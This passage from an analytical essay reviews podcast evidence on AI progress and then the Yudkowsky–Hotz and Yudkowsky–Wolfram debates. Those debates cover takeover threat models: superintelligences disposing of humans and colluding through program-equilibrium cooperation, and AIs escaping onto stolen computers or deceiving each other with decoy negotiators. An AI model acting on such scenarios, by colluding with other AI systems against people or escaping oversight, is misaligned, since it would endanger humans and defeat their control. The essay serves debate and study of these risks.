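This matters for Shulman's feedback loop, because a thousand copies of an AI that programs well but lacks research taste would mostly be waiting for the same chips. Patel asked how much faster the Gemini programme would go with ten times the computing power, and Douglas guessed about five times. Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5, but it is log 5 / log 10, or about 0.7. At 0.7, doubling the computing power speeds up research by 62%, compared with 41% at 0.5. Neither figure measures how much extra researchers would add if the chips stayed fixed. Christiano was unsure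 about that quantity when he gave even odds that software alone could drive an explosion.

It also seemed to Patel, from what he had heard, that AGI was more likely to come from many researchers each finding small improvements that add up than from somebody discovering a new algorithm one day and having AGI the next. Douglas said that this felt like the correct story, and Bricken agreed, especially while hardware was scarce. Hanson and Yudkowsky had failed to settle this question in 2008, and here two people who did AI research sided with Hanson. The evidence would be stronger if Patel hadn't suggested the conclusion himself. Douglas and Bricken's experience was also limited to one way of building AI, so it can't rule out a better one.

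Researchers who had trained large models already knew that small-scale results can mislead. Outsiders had less chance to learn this, because companies publish the scaling curves that held up in larger models.

### Training after pretraining

After pretraining, companies train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks, a stage they call post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, based on people's ratings or on answers a computer can check. When Patel interviewed Schulman in May 2024, he pointed out that the latest GPT-4 was about 100 points above the original on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers. A gap of that size means people prefer the newer model about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training. He added that doing it well takes a lot of tacit knowledge, which protects the leading companies somewhat, though competitors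 can copy part of the result by training on a better model's answers.

OpenAI had published the basic method in 2022, so what was new in the interview was how much more companies could gain from it. Four months later, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) provides the clearest confirmation by comparing GPT-4o with o3, a successor to o1. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

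Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found something similar in reasoning models that anyone can download. Models with the same pretraining loss still improved about half as fast (35% to 75%) as the best such models overall. He wasn't sure the result would apply to the leading companies' private models.

The evidence on Schulman's other claim, about tacit knowledge, is mixed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suspects that both companies got the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning and that Anthropic got it later. If so, knowing that a method works isn't enough to reproduce its results quickly. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to o1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI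 first showed o1, and published much of its method. Anthropic's delay could also have been due to its priorities.

In 2023 Patel asked Amodei whether models would learn to carry out long tasks without losing track of what they were doing. Amodei thought reinforcement learning would teach them to, and he didn't expect this to need "a substantial amount of additional compute". His prediction was new and specific, but it was wrong. According to a comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, the computing power used for reinforcement learning had nearly caught up with that used for pretraining by the time of xAI's Grok 4, in mid-2025. Two months after Amodei's interview, Christiano told Patel that he worried about the cost of training models for long tasks. His concern was closer to what happened, although the companies were willing to pay.

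When Douglas and Bricken returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025, the first topic was how far reinforcement learning could scale. In the podcast's early 2026 episode *Dario Amodei*, Patel complained that reinforcement learning had no public scaling law, unlike pretraining. Amodei replied that it scales in the same way, with performance rising in a straight line with the logarithm of training time. If ten times as much training adds ten points to a score, the next ten points need ten times as much again.

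He acknowledged that other companies had already published such lines for mathematics contests. He added that Anthropic saw them across a wide variety of tasks, but he gave no slope and named none of the tasks. The straight line can't continue forever, because nobody can score more than 100% on a contest. Researchers at Meta had published an S-shaped curve for reinforcement learning in October 2025, and such a curve looks straight in the middle.

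Amodei also expected that training on enough different tasks would make models better at tasks they hadn't trained on, as had happened with text when OpenAI moved from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of four measures of progress, which was based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2. Models get five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hadn't focused on this kind of setting, which might explain why the models got no extra benefit there.

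### Whether pretraining had run out

By the end of 2024, many people thought pretraining was close to exhausted. That December, Sutskever told a conference that pretraining as we know it would end because there is only one internet to train on. A month later, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* of growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall".

Sutskever developed the point in a conversation with Patel in November 2025. He called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thought the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He doubted that making everything a hundred times larger would transform what AI could do, and mentioned a new recipe for pretraining as one possible way forward. A few months later Amodei told Patel that pretraining was "continuing to give us gains". Neither man gave a figure for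 loss, and both had a commercial interest in their positions. Sutskever's company had far less computing power than its competitors, so a return to research would suit it, while Amodei was buying enormous amounts of computing power.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures a year after Sutskever's interview. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots the loss of the 13 models by date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

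At first sight, Sutskever was right about the past but wrong about what came next. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5, so almost all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Pretraining then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards.

Flat loss doesn't prove that scaling had stopped working, because OpenAI may not have been scaling. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, OpenAI then fixed the problem, applied two years of saved-up research at once and trained several larger models in quick succession. If gw is right, OpenAI had its own version of the graveyard that Douglas and Patel talked about. The factor of seven would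 also be less impressive, because almost any recovery looks steep after two years of failure.

The faster fall would be hard to explain if OpenAI had kept the same recipe. Under DeepMind's formula, each tenfold increase in computing power helps less than the last, so computing power would have to grow by more than seven times as many factors of ten each year to make the line seven times steeper. Better methods are the more natural explanation, and AI systems may have helped to find them. If so, Sutskever could say that research had restarted progress, as he expected. If most of the gain came from larger runs that OpenAI had put off, Amodei's view looks better. Raschka, who thinks pretraining never plateaued, asks for the same chart with computing power in place of dates. That chart would help a lot in deciding between these explanations, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

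The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI took the text from its own code and admits that there isn't much of it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this could have produced the shape of the curve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict. If a model needed 10% fewer tokens for the same text but was equally good overall, its loss would rise from 0.91 to 1.01. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart may leave out some real progress after GPT-4.

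Anthropic published its own curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows loss falling over time at Anthropic too, which confirms what Amodei had told Patel. Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, also notes that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

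### Telling information from promotion

Amodei's remark about pretraining was true, but it should have changed listeners' views very little at the time, because he would probably have said the same thing if it were false. Suppose you thought there was a 50% chance that pretraining was still producing gains at Anthropic. You might expect its chief executive to say so 95% of the time if it was, and 80% of the time if it wasn't, since he has investors and recruits to think about. Hearing him say it should then raise your estimate only to 54%.

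Douglas had much less reason to volunteer that promising ideas often fail on large models. If you thought he was 30% likely to say this if it was true and 5% likely if it was false, the same calculation would raise your confidence in the claim from 50% to 86%. These percentages are made up, but their ratio matters, and a listener can usually guess whether it is close to one. OpenAI's loss figures are also good evidence by this standard, because Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

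The test works better on single claims than on speakers. Douglas had an ordinary motive for saying that research was short of computing power, since researchers always want more of it. But he said that ten times the computing power would make research five times faster, when someone who only wanted to argue for more chips could have said ten times faster.

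## The Yudkowsky–Hotz debate of August 2023

On 15 August 2023, Patel moderated a 90-minute debate between Yudkowsky and George Hotz, streamed live on Twitter and YouTube. They discussed systems that nobody had built, whereas Patel's guests from AI companies talked about systems they were building. Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023) reproduces the opening, in which Patel told viewers he would "mostly stay out of the way". Hotz therefore chose most of the topics and tended to pick a new one once Yudkowsky had answered.

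Hotz accepted at the start that an AI could improve itself. He also accepted the orthogonality thesis, so he didn't assume that an intelligent AI would be kind. Four minutes in, he denied that an AI could go critical on a server farm and kill everyone with diamond nanobots. He called this an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence.

Yudkowsky replied at 5:00 that AI didn't have to advance that fast, because a large enough gap between AIs and people would be fatal however long it took to open up. He asked Hotz how big the gap in ability and speed would have to be. Hotz asked him about timing instead.

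### Whether speed matters

At 11:00 Yudkowsky asked why timing mattered. Hotz said it tells you when to shut the AI down, and Yudkowsky answered that nobody will know exactly when the dangerous AI is about to arrive. They agreed that growth wouldn't be strictly hyperbolic, meaning it wouldn't reach infinity on a fixed date, although Yudkowsky thought it might come close in practice. At 14:00 Hotz returned to doubling times. He said the economy keeps doubling and this is mostly good, so the question is how fast is too fast. Yudkowsky thought it depended on what was growing, and he was happy for almost everything to grow quickly except things like weapons, viruses and computer chips.

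At 40:00 Hotz tried to get Yudkowsky on record as agreeing that there would be no foom. Yudkowsky said he hadn't agreed to that. He still thought foom could happen, but his argument didn't depend on it, because he thought AI could kill everyone without it. Hotz claimed the same agreement again at about 1:19:00. In his closing remarks, at 1:29:00, Hotz said he had come to argue against a foom within ten years and that Yudkowsky had dismissed the subject. Yudkowsky repeated that he disagreed about foom but didn't need it for his argument.

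When Yudkowsky said he didn't need foom for his argument, Hotz seems to have heard him give it up. The mistake mattered because Hotz thought Yudkowsky's case depended on every one of its claims, so giving up foom would have meant losing the debate. Yudkowsky thought there were many routes to the same outcome, and that blocking one of them proved very little. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, had trouble working out what Hotz's argument was.

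At 1:02:30 Hotz asked how the AI would kill people. Yudkowsky said he expected nanotechnology, but that listeners who found it incredible could leave it out. Hotz kept attacking it, saying that designing nanobots was a hard search problem, and Yudkowsky kept asking how he knew. Hotz gave a better answer the next day on his blog, geohot. He argued that since everyone accepts that a superintelligence won't crack the AES encryption standard, they should also accept that other searches may stay hard. This is a reasonable warning against treating intelligence as magic, but AES is an unusual case. Cryptographers designed it so that a nearly correct key gives you no clue to the right one, whereas a nearly correct protein can teach you something. Both men had cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Hotz observed that it needed data, and Yudkowsky observed that it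 needed no new experiments.

A viewer's LessWrong post, *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, complains that the debaters spent too little time on foom, even though they disagreed about it. That seems right. Foom may not be a crux for Yudkowsky, but it is for many listeners, who would worry much less if they expected decades of warning.

Yudkowsky also may not be as indifferent to speed as he sounded. In 2021 he had told Christiano that speed was a large part of the threat. In the debate, at 43:00, Hotz said that time would let people solve alignment. Yudkowsky laughed and said he had seen the people working on it, and they weren't going to solve it. So he thinks extra time wouldn't help if the same people spent it in the same way. But four months before the debate, he had told Patel he wanted a halt long enough for enhanced humans to solve alignment, which would take a lot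 of time.

Hotz then said that politicians would want to know whether superintelligence was one year away, or ten, or a thousand. Nobody asked Yudkowsky whether he would still expect everyone to die if it took a thousand years. If he would, speed doesn't matter to him; otherwise, he and Hotz agree that speed matters and disagree about how slow is slow enough, which would have been much more useful to debate.

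At 44:15 Hotz said there would be no superintelligence within ten years. Yudkowsky asked how he knew. Hotz admitted that prediction is hard but said that in 2015 he had predicted there would be no self-driving cars for ten years. By the time of the debate, however, Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in driverless cars.

### Hotz's numbers, and newer ones

The geohot post includes a calculation meant to show that "the rise of the thinking machines will be slow and predictable". Hotz put the computing power of all the world's machines at 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is 10^21 arithmetic operations a second). He put that of all its people at 160,000 zettaflops, or 2 × 10^16 operations a second for each of 8 billion brains.

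The machines' computing power therefore had to grow 80,000-fold to catch up, which takes slightly more than sixteen doublings. Hotz estimated that the world was adding 0.5 zettaflops a year, a quarter of what it already had, and called this a doubling every four years. At that rate the machines would catch up after 65 years, in 2088.

Hotz's doubling time doesn't quite follow from his production figure. If production stays at 0.5 zettaflops a year, the first doubling takes four years and the second takes eight. Hotz assumed that production would grow in proportion to the total, but then the total grows by 25% a year and doubles in about 3.1 years. This correction alone brings the date forward to 2074.

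The larger problem is that computing power for AI is growing much faster than Hotz assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI put the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold and sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, though it isn't statistically significant. These figures cover only new chips, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, total computing power eventually grows at that rate too. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The table starts from Hotz's 2 zettaflops in August 2023 and changes only the growth rate.

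| Growth rate | Time to double | Time to grow 80,000-fold | Machines match people in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz's estimate | 4 years | 65 years | 2088 |
| Hotz's production figure, compounded | 3.1 years | 51 years | 2074 |
| Epoch AI, 2.5-fold a year | 9 months | 12 years | 2035 |
| Epoch AI, 3.3-fold a year | 7 months | 9.5 years | 2033 |

Starting from a newer estimate gives nearly the same date. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that Epoch compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they can do. An H100 does about 2 × 10^15 of these a second, so the total is 30 zettaflops, whereas Hotz's schedule would have reached 3 by then. Getting from 30 to 160,000 takes 12.4 doublings, or a little over nine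 years at nine months each, which again leads to 2035. Counting 16-bit operations instead, which are more precise, halves the starting figure and adds nine months.

Nobody knows how many operations per second are equivalent to a human brain, so Hotz's figure of 160,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. An error that large would move the date by 13 years at his growth rate, or by two and a half years at Epoch AI's.

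Growth may well slow before 2035. Matching 160,000 zettaflops would take about 80 billion H100s, which at 700 watts each would use around sixteen times as much electricity as the world now generates. Chips would have to become far more efficient first. But an AI doesn't need as much computing power as all of humanity to be dangerous. When Hotz raised the comparison at 32:30, Yudkowsky objected that people combine their thinking very badly. They had just discussed the game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Hotz thought the crowd would have won with more practice. Yudkowsky answered that no number of people, however practised, could beat Stockfish 15, a chess program that runs on an ordinary computer.

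Hotz finished with the economy. The human population has never doubled in less than about 35 years, so machines that double every four years are multiplying nearly ten times faster. He expected machines to gradually take over the world's work, and the economy's doubling time to fall from 23 years to about two. "That doesn't sound like doom, that sounds awesome!" he wrote. With a nine-month doubling time for machines, the same reasoning has the economy doubling every six months. The reasoning is weak, because computing power has multiplied since 2023 without much effect on world output. But even Hotz's two-year figure is faster than the four-year doubling that Christiano uses to define a slow takeoff, which Christiano thinks is dangerous. Hotz disagreed with Yudkowsky about speed, but he predicted growth that people on Yudkowsky's side would also call a takeoff.

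At 1:13:00 they argued about the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Yudkowsky guessed that the brain uses about a million times the minimum, while Hotz thought brains might already be at the limit. Hotz's own numbers support Yudkowsky, since a 20-watt brain doing 2 × 10^16 operations a second uses over 300,000 times the one-bit minimum on each operation. The gap is smaller if each operation erases many bits, but closing it would require erasing hundreds of thousands of bits per operation. The answer matters little, because a data centre can use far more than 20 watts.

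### Why the AIs would take sides

At 26:30 Yudkowsky compared people to planets, the AIs that help them to moons, and other AIs to suns. He said no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun. Hotz asked why the suns would work together, and why the conflict would be humans against machines when people fight wars against each other.

Yudkowsky first gave his usual reason for expecting AIs to turn on people, which is that they would have another use for our atoms. Hotz replied that he would fight back, with other people and AIs on his side, and that an AI could get atoms more easily elsewhere, for instance on Jupiter. At 46:00, Yudkowsky gave a stronger reason, that a superintelligence would deal with people first because they, unlike Jupiter, can build another superintelligence.

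Hotz was more worried that AIs would give people everything they wanted. He had told Lex Fridman the same thing that summer, describing people amusing themselves to death in front of an endless TikTok feed (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for George Hotz*). He thought the AIs might come back to attack him once they had taken the other planets and built a Dyson sphere, but he saw no reason to worry about violence until then.

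At 1:18:45 Patel asked why they wouldn't kill him at that point. Hotz said it would be slow, and so a problem for future generations, perhaps in a thousand years. Yudkowsky said that exponential growth doesn't work like that. The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky. Everything people have built weighs about 10^15 kilograms, and Mercury, Mars, the Moon, Jupiter's moons and the asteroids together weigh about 10^24, which is around 30 doublings more. If the economy kept doubling every 23 years, that growth would take 700 years, not far from Hotz's guess. It would take 60 years at the two-year doubling time that Hotz called awesome the next day.

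By then the debate had come back to whether AIs could cooperate with each other. Hotz argued that they couldn't unless they had solved alignment, since each would need to know what the others wanted. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence could of course solve alignment. At 1:24:00 Hotz said this was the whole crux. He thought it was impossible to prove that the other side would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, so the AIs would betray each other forever. Yudkowsky replied that the AIs would badly want a solution and would be clever enough to find one.

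In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether AIs would agree to exclude people or keep the laws that protect them. Hotz instead expected permanent conflict.

### Cooperation between programs that read each other

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives typical payoffs, with yours first.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
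|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you get one more point by defecting. The same is true for them, so you both defect and get 1 each, when you could have had 2 each. Promises don't help, because you would also gain by breaking them.

The game changes if each player submits a computer program and the programs can read each other before choosing. The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is what the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. But it is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out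 that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make them defect against each other. A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if both do this, neither ever finishes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a way round both problems. Yudkowsky was one of its six authors. The paper describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof, in the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No program can exploit FairBot as long as the axioms prove only true statements, because there is then no proof that a defector will cooperate.

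When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. It seems just as consistent for both proof searches to fail as for both to succeed. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, determines which happens. It says that the axioms can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only when they can also prove P itself. They can't prove that sentence for every statement P, because they can't establish in general that their own proofs are reliable.

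Let P be the statement that two FairBots cooperate with each other. If P has a proof, each FairBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true. The axioms are enough to prove this implication, because the reasoning uses only FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, so the FairBots find it and cooperate.

To prove that the FairBots cooperate, logicians can write a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then the FairBots cooperate". The proof then goes as follows.

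1. Suppose L has a proof.
2. Then the axioms can also prove that L has a proof, since checking a proof is a mechanical task.
3. Combining this with L itself gives a proof that the FairBots cooperate.
4. The FairBots find that proof, so they do cooperate.
5. So if L has a proof, the FairBots cooperate. This is exactly what L states, so steps 1 to 4 have proved L.
6. Since L now has a proof, the FairBots cooperate.

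No similar argument makes them defect, because FairBot defects when its search fails, whether or not there is a proof that the other program will defect.

The two programs don't have to be copies, and can be written in different languages. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each program can extract the half it needs, so both cooperate, and Löb's theorem applies as before. A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) divides this claim into two parts, that they cooperate and that neither player does better by switching. A player who switches to a program that defects gets 1, because the other program also defects, and a player who switches to one that cooperates gets at most 2.

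FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn it 3 points. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot looks for a second proof, that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. It looks for this proof using a slightly stronger set of axioms, which includes the assumption that the original axioms are consistent. Without that assumption, PrudentBot couldn't prove that a copy of itself would defect against DefectBot, so two copies would fail to cooperate. The table shows the points that the program on the left gets against each of the others.

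| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

To explain why PrudentBot is right to exploit CooperateBot, the paper jokingly compares CooperateBot to a cold virus. The virus could have mutated and put you in hospital, but it didn't, and you don't repay it by infecting your friends. You owe it nothing, because it wasn't responding to what you would do. The comparison bears on the debate because, if AIs can predict each other accurately and people can't predict them, the AIs have a reason to cooperate with each other that doesn't extend to people. Yudkowsky was describing roughly that future.

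### What Hotz objected to

In the geohot post, Hotz accepted that this research worked for "modal agents", the class of programs that includes FairBot and PrudentBot, but he thought the problem was clearly unsolvable for programs in general. He was 99% sure that solving it was impossible for two complex systems in the real world with limited time.

Hotz is right that no method can work out what every possible program will do. Alan Turing proved a version of this in 1936. But FairBot doesn't need to work out what every program will do, because it defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two players who want to cooperate can choose programs that are easy to reason about.

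The time limit doesn't rule out cooperation either. A finite FairBot can search proofs up to a certain length and defect if it finds nothing. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, by the mathematician Andrew Critch, proves a version of Löb's theorem for such programs, so they still cooperate if the limit is high enough. But Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that even the finite versions might be too slow to be practical, and trying every proof in turn could be. A clever AI might be able to narrow the search, but nobody has shown that this would work for systems as complicated as the ones Hotz had in mind.

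Hotz's objection about the design of AI is more serious. In the post he changed his view of the crux from whether AIs can cooperate to whether they will look like formal systems or like "inscrutable weight matrices", and he expected something like the matrices forever. Nobody knows how to prove that a neural network with billions of parameters will cooperate. Yudkowsky had doubted, at 50:00, that superintelligences would still look like weight matrices. He expected today's kind of AI to become able to rewrite itself, though he wasn't certain.

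There are two ways around this that don't require AIs to change their design, one of which uses simulation. A program can cooperate outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy what it does. Two such programs don't simulate each other forever, because eventually one simulated copy cooperates without running another simulation, and the rest copy it. Running a neural network is much easier than proving a theorem about it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, shows that these programs can also cooperate with programs that search for proofs.

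The other way is for each AI to write a short, readable program to negotiate for it. The two programs can then reason about each other even though the AIs that wrote them remain inscrutable. LessWrong readers who disagreed with Hotz suggested this, partly to answer his most practical objection, made in the geohot post, that he would never show his source code to someone he was bargaining with. With negotiators, neither side has to show its own source code, and the negotiators can meet on a sealed computer that reveals only the result. People who can't read each other's minds could use the same method.

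But somebody still has to enforce the result. An AI could send a negotiator that knows nothing of its real plans, collect whatever the other side concedes, and then break the deal. Simulation has a similar weakness, since an AI can give the other side a harmless version of itself to simulate and then run something else. FairBot avoids the problem only because the formal setup guarantees that the code it reads is the code that will act. Barasz and colleagues list this perfectly reliable exchange of source code among the most artificial features of their setup.

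AIs might get some of that reliability from hardware, though Hotz, who had unlocked the iPhone, had more reason than most people to doubt hardware guarantees. Phones already contain chips that can confirm to others what software the phone is running. An AI might also send another AI a program designed to give the right answer within ten seconds on a particular chip, when faking the answer on any other machine would take twenty. Or two AIs could jointly build a third, inspect it together, and let it enforce their agreement. All of these methods might work for AIs in well-run data centres with plenty of time, but they look much less promising for AIs that have escaped onto stolen computers and have no reason to trust the hardware.

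Even AIs that trusted each other perfectly would face a bargaining problem in dividing up the solar system, because many different agreements are better than war and each side prefers a different one. Barasz and colleagues say their programs don't show how to choose between such agreements, and they list games with three or more players as another open problem. When they ask whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they answer "no, not yet", which is more cautious than what Yudkowsky, one of the paper's co-authors, told Hotz.

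Hotz's 99% is still too confident. The one-shot dilemma is the hardest case, and agents who expect to meet again can often cooperate without proofs. Suppose both players cooperate until one of them defects, and then defect forever. With the payoffs above, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the chance of another round is at least one half. People and countries often make agreements on this basis, without proof that the other side will comply. This approach fails when one surprise attack can destroy the other side, because then there is no next round. Hotz would have had a stronger case if he had argued that AIs will usually be in that position.

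### If the AIs did fight each other

At 1:27:00 Patel asked how any of this would save people, even if Hotz was right. Hotz fell back on the arguments that nature still exists alongside humans and that AIs might like us enough to keep us. Neither argument involves the prisoner's dilemma. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, written by a viewer, makes the same objection, that AIs wouldn't be friendly to people just because they failed to cooperate with each other.

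Constant war between AIs could easily make things worse for people. An AI with no rivals might leave people alone because doing so would take almost none of its resources. An AI fighting for survival needs all the energy and chips it can get, and can't let its enemies use people against it. People would be the weakest and least intelligent side in such a war, so they would be more likely to be used by one of the AIs than to play the AIs off against each other.

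Hotz also undermined his own argument by describing how AIs with different goals might gang up on one of their number and divide what it owned. Their alliance would only have to last until the victim was gone, so it wouldn't help the victim if they betrayed each other the next day. If ten AIs can do this to an eleventh, they can do it to people, who would be easier to beat.

Hotz's plan to defend himself with his own AIs has another difficulty, which is that it works only if they stay loyal to him. Yet he also argued that AIs couldn't cooperate because nobody can solve alignment, and he asked Yudkowsky whether people would be fine if it was unsolvable. If it is, Hotz can't rely on his own AIs either. He could answer that weaker AIs are easier to control, and that his computers have always done what he told them. But then he would need weaker AIs to hold off stronger ones, and he still hadn't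 answered Yudkowsky's question about how large a gap would be fatal.

Cooperation between AIs was therefore not a double crux. It may have been a crux for Hotz, although he had replaced it with a different one by the next day. Yudkowsky would have expected people to die whether or not the AIs cooperated. In his closing argument, he compared schemes for playing superintelligences off against each other to perpetual-motion machines. An inventor can keep adding gears until nobody can find the flaw, but none of the gears creates energy. Similarly, he said, none of the AIs wants people to be alive and free, so no arrangement of them will produce that result.

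The comparison holds only if none of the AIs would care about people. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about that, whereas the law that rules out perpetual motion has no known exceptions. If even one powerful AI cared a little, binding agreements would let it bargain with the others for people's survival. This would reverse Hotz's argument, because people would have more hope if the AIs could keep their promises. Neither Hotz nor Yudkowsky raised this possibility.

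## The Yudkowsky–Wolfram conversation of November 2024

Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram talked for four hours and 19 minutes on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, which released the recording on 11 November 2024. The conversation was slower and friendlier than Yudkowsky's debate with Hotz. Wolfram kept asking what Yudkowsky's words meant, and some of those questions took twenty minutes. Wolfram has spent about forty years studying very simple programs and how far anyone can predict what they do, and many of his questions came from that work.

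### Consciousness, value and physics

The chapter list in MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) suggests how far the conversation wandered. Yudkowsky and Wolfram reached existential risk after 20 minutes and left it three minutes later for consciousness. Existential risk came up again at 40 minutes, together with digital immortality, but it isn't in another chapter title until just past the three-hour mark. In between, they discussed ethics, mathematical truth, quantum mechanics and whether an AI would perceive the same physical laws as people do.

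Consciousness came up because Yudkowsky and Wolfram were discussing what would be lost if AIs replaced people. Somebody might think the replacement less tragic if the AIs were conscious and enjoyed themselves. Wolfram asked where the boundary of consciousness lies if it doesn't require the exact design of a human brain. He also asked how Yudkowsky would feel about a person's mind moving gradually into a machine as the brain failed, and whether that would count as a "fun-preserving outcome".

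The LessWrong post *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories*, written by a listener about an hour into the recording, quotes the exchange that best shows how Yudkowsky and Wolfram differ. Yudkowsky said the universe "gets a little darker" each time somebody dies from a bullet or old age, even though the atoms carry on as before. Wolfram replied, "Viscerally, I agree with you. Scientifically, I have a bit of a hard time." He thought ethics was about how people happen to feel, and that some people might put the planet ahead of humanity.

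None of this bears on whether AI will kill everyone. Two people can disagree completely about why extinction would be bad and still work out together how likely it is. Another listener made this complaint in *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, also on LessWrong. Wolfram had argued that an AI thinking a million times faster than people might lack our concept of space and might have a valid physics that is alien to us, but that the AI would still appear to us to follow our physics. The listener thought people could then use their own physics to work out whether the AI would kill them.

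### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram's main idea is computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find out what it will do is to go through all its steps. In Northeastern University's *Stephen Wolfram Shares His Vision for Humanity's AI Future*, he describes this as being unable to jump ahead to the answer.

Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. In one that he calls Rule 30, each cell is black or white. At each step, if a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's colour. The table shows the result of applying the rule five times, starting with one black cell.

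| Step | Cells | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | □□□□□■□□□□□ | black |
| 1 | □□□□■■■□□□□ | black |
| 2 | □□□■■□□■□□□ | white |
| 3 | □□■■□■■■■□□ | black |
| 4 | □■■□□■□□□■□ | black |
| 5 | ■■□■■■■□■■■ | black |

The rule takes two sentences to state, but the middle cell soon seems to change at random. About half of its first million colours are black, so a guess about any one of them has roughly an even chance of being right. Wolfram believes there is no real shortcut to finding the colour at step n, and in 2019 he offered $10,000 to anyone who could settle whether it takes at least about n steps of work.

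The left end of the pattern is easy to predict, though. The cell just outside it is white, with a white cell on its left and a black one on its right, so the rule always turns it black. You can therefore tell, without running the steps, that after a million of them the cell a million places to the left of the start will be black. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) calls predictable features like this "pockets of computational reducibility" and holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many of them.

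### What it implies about AI

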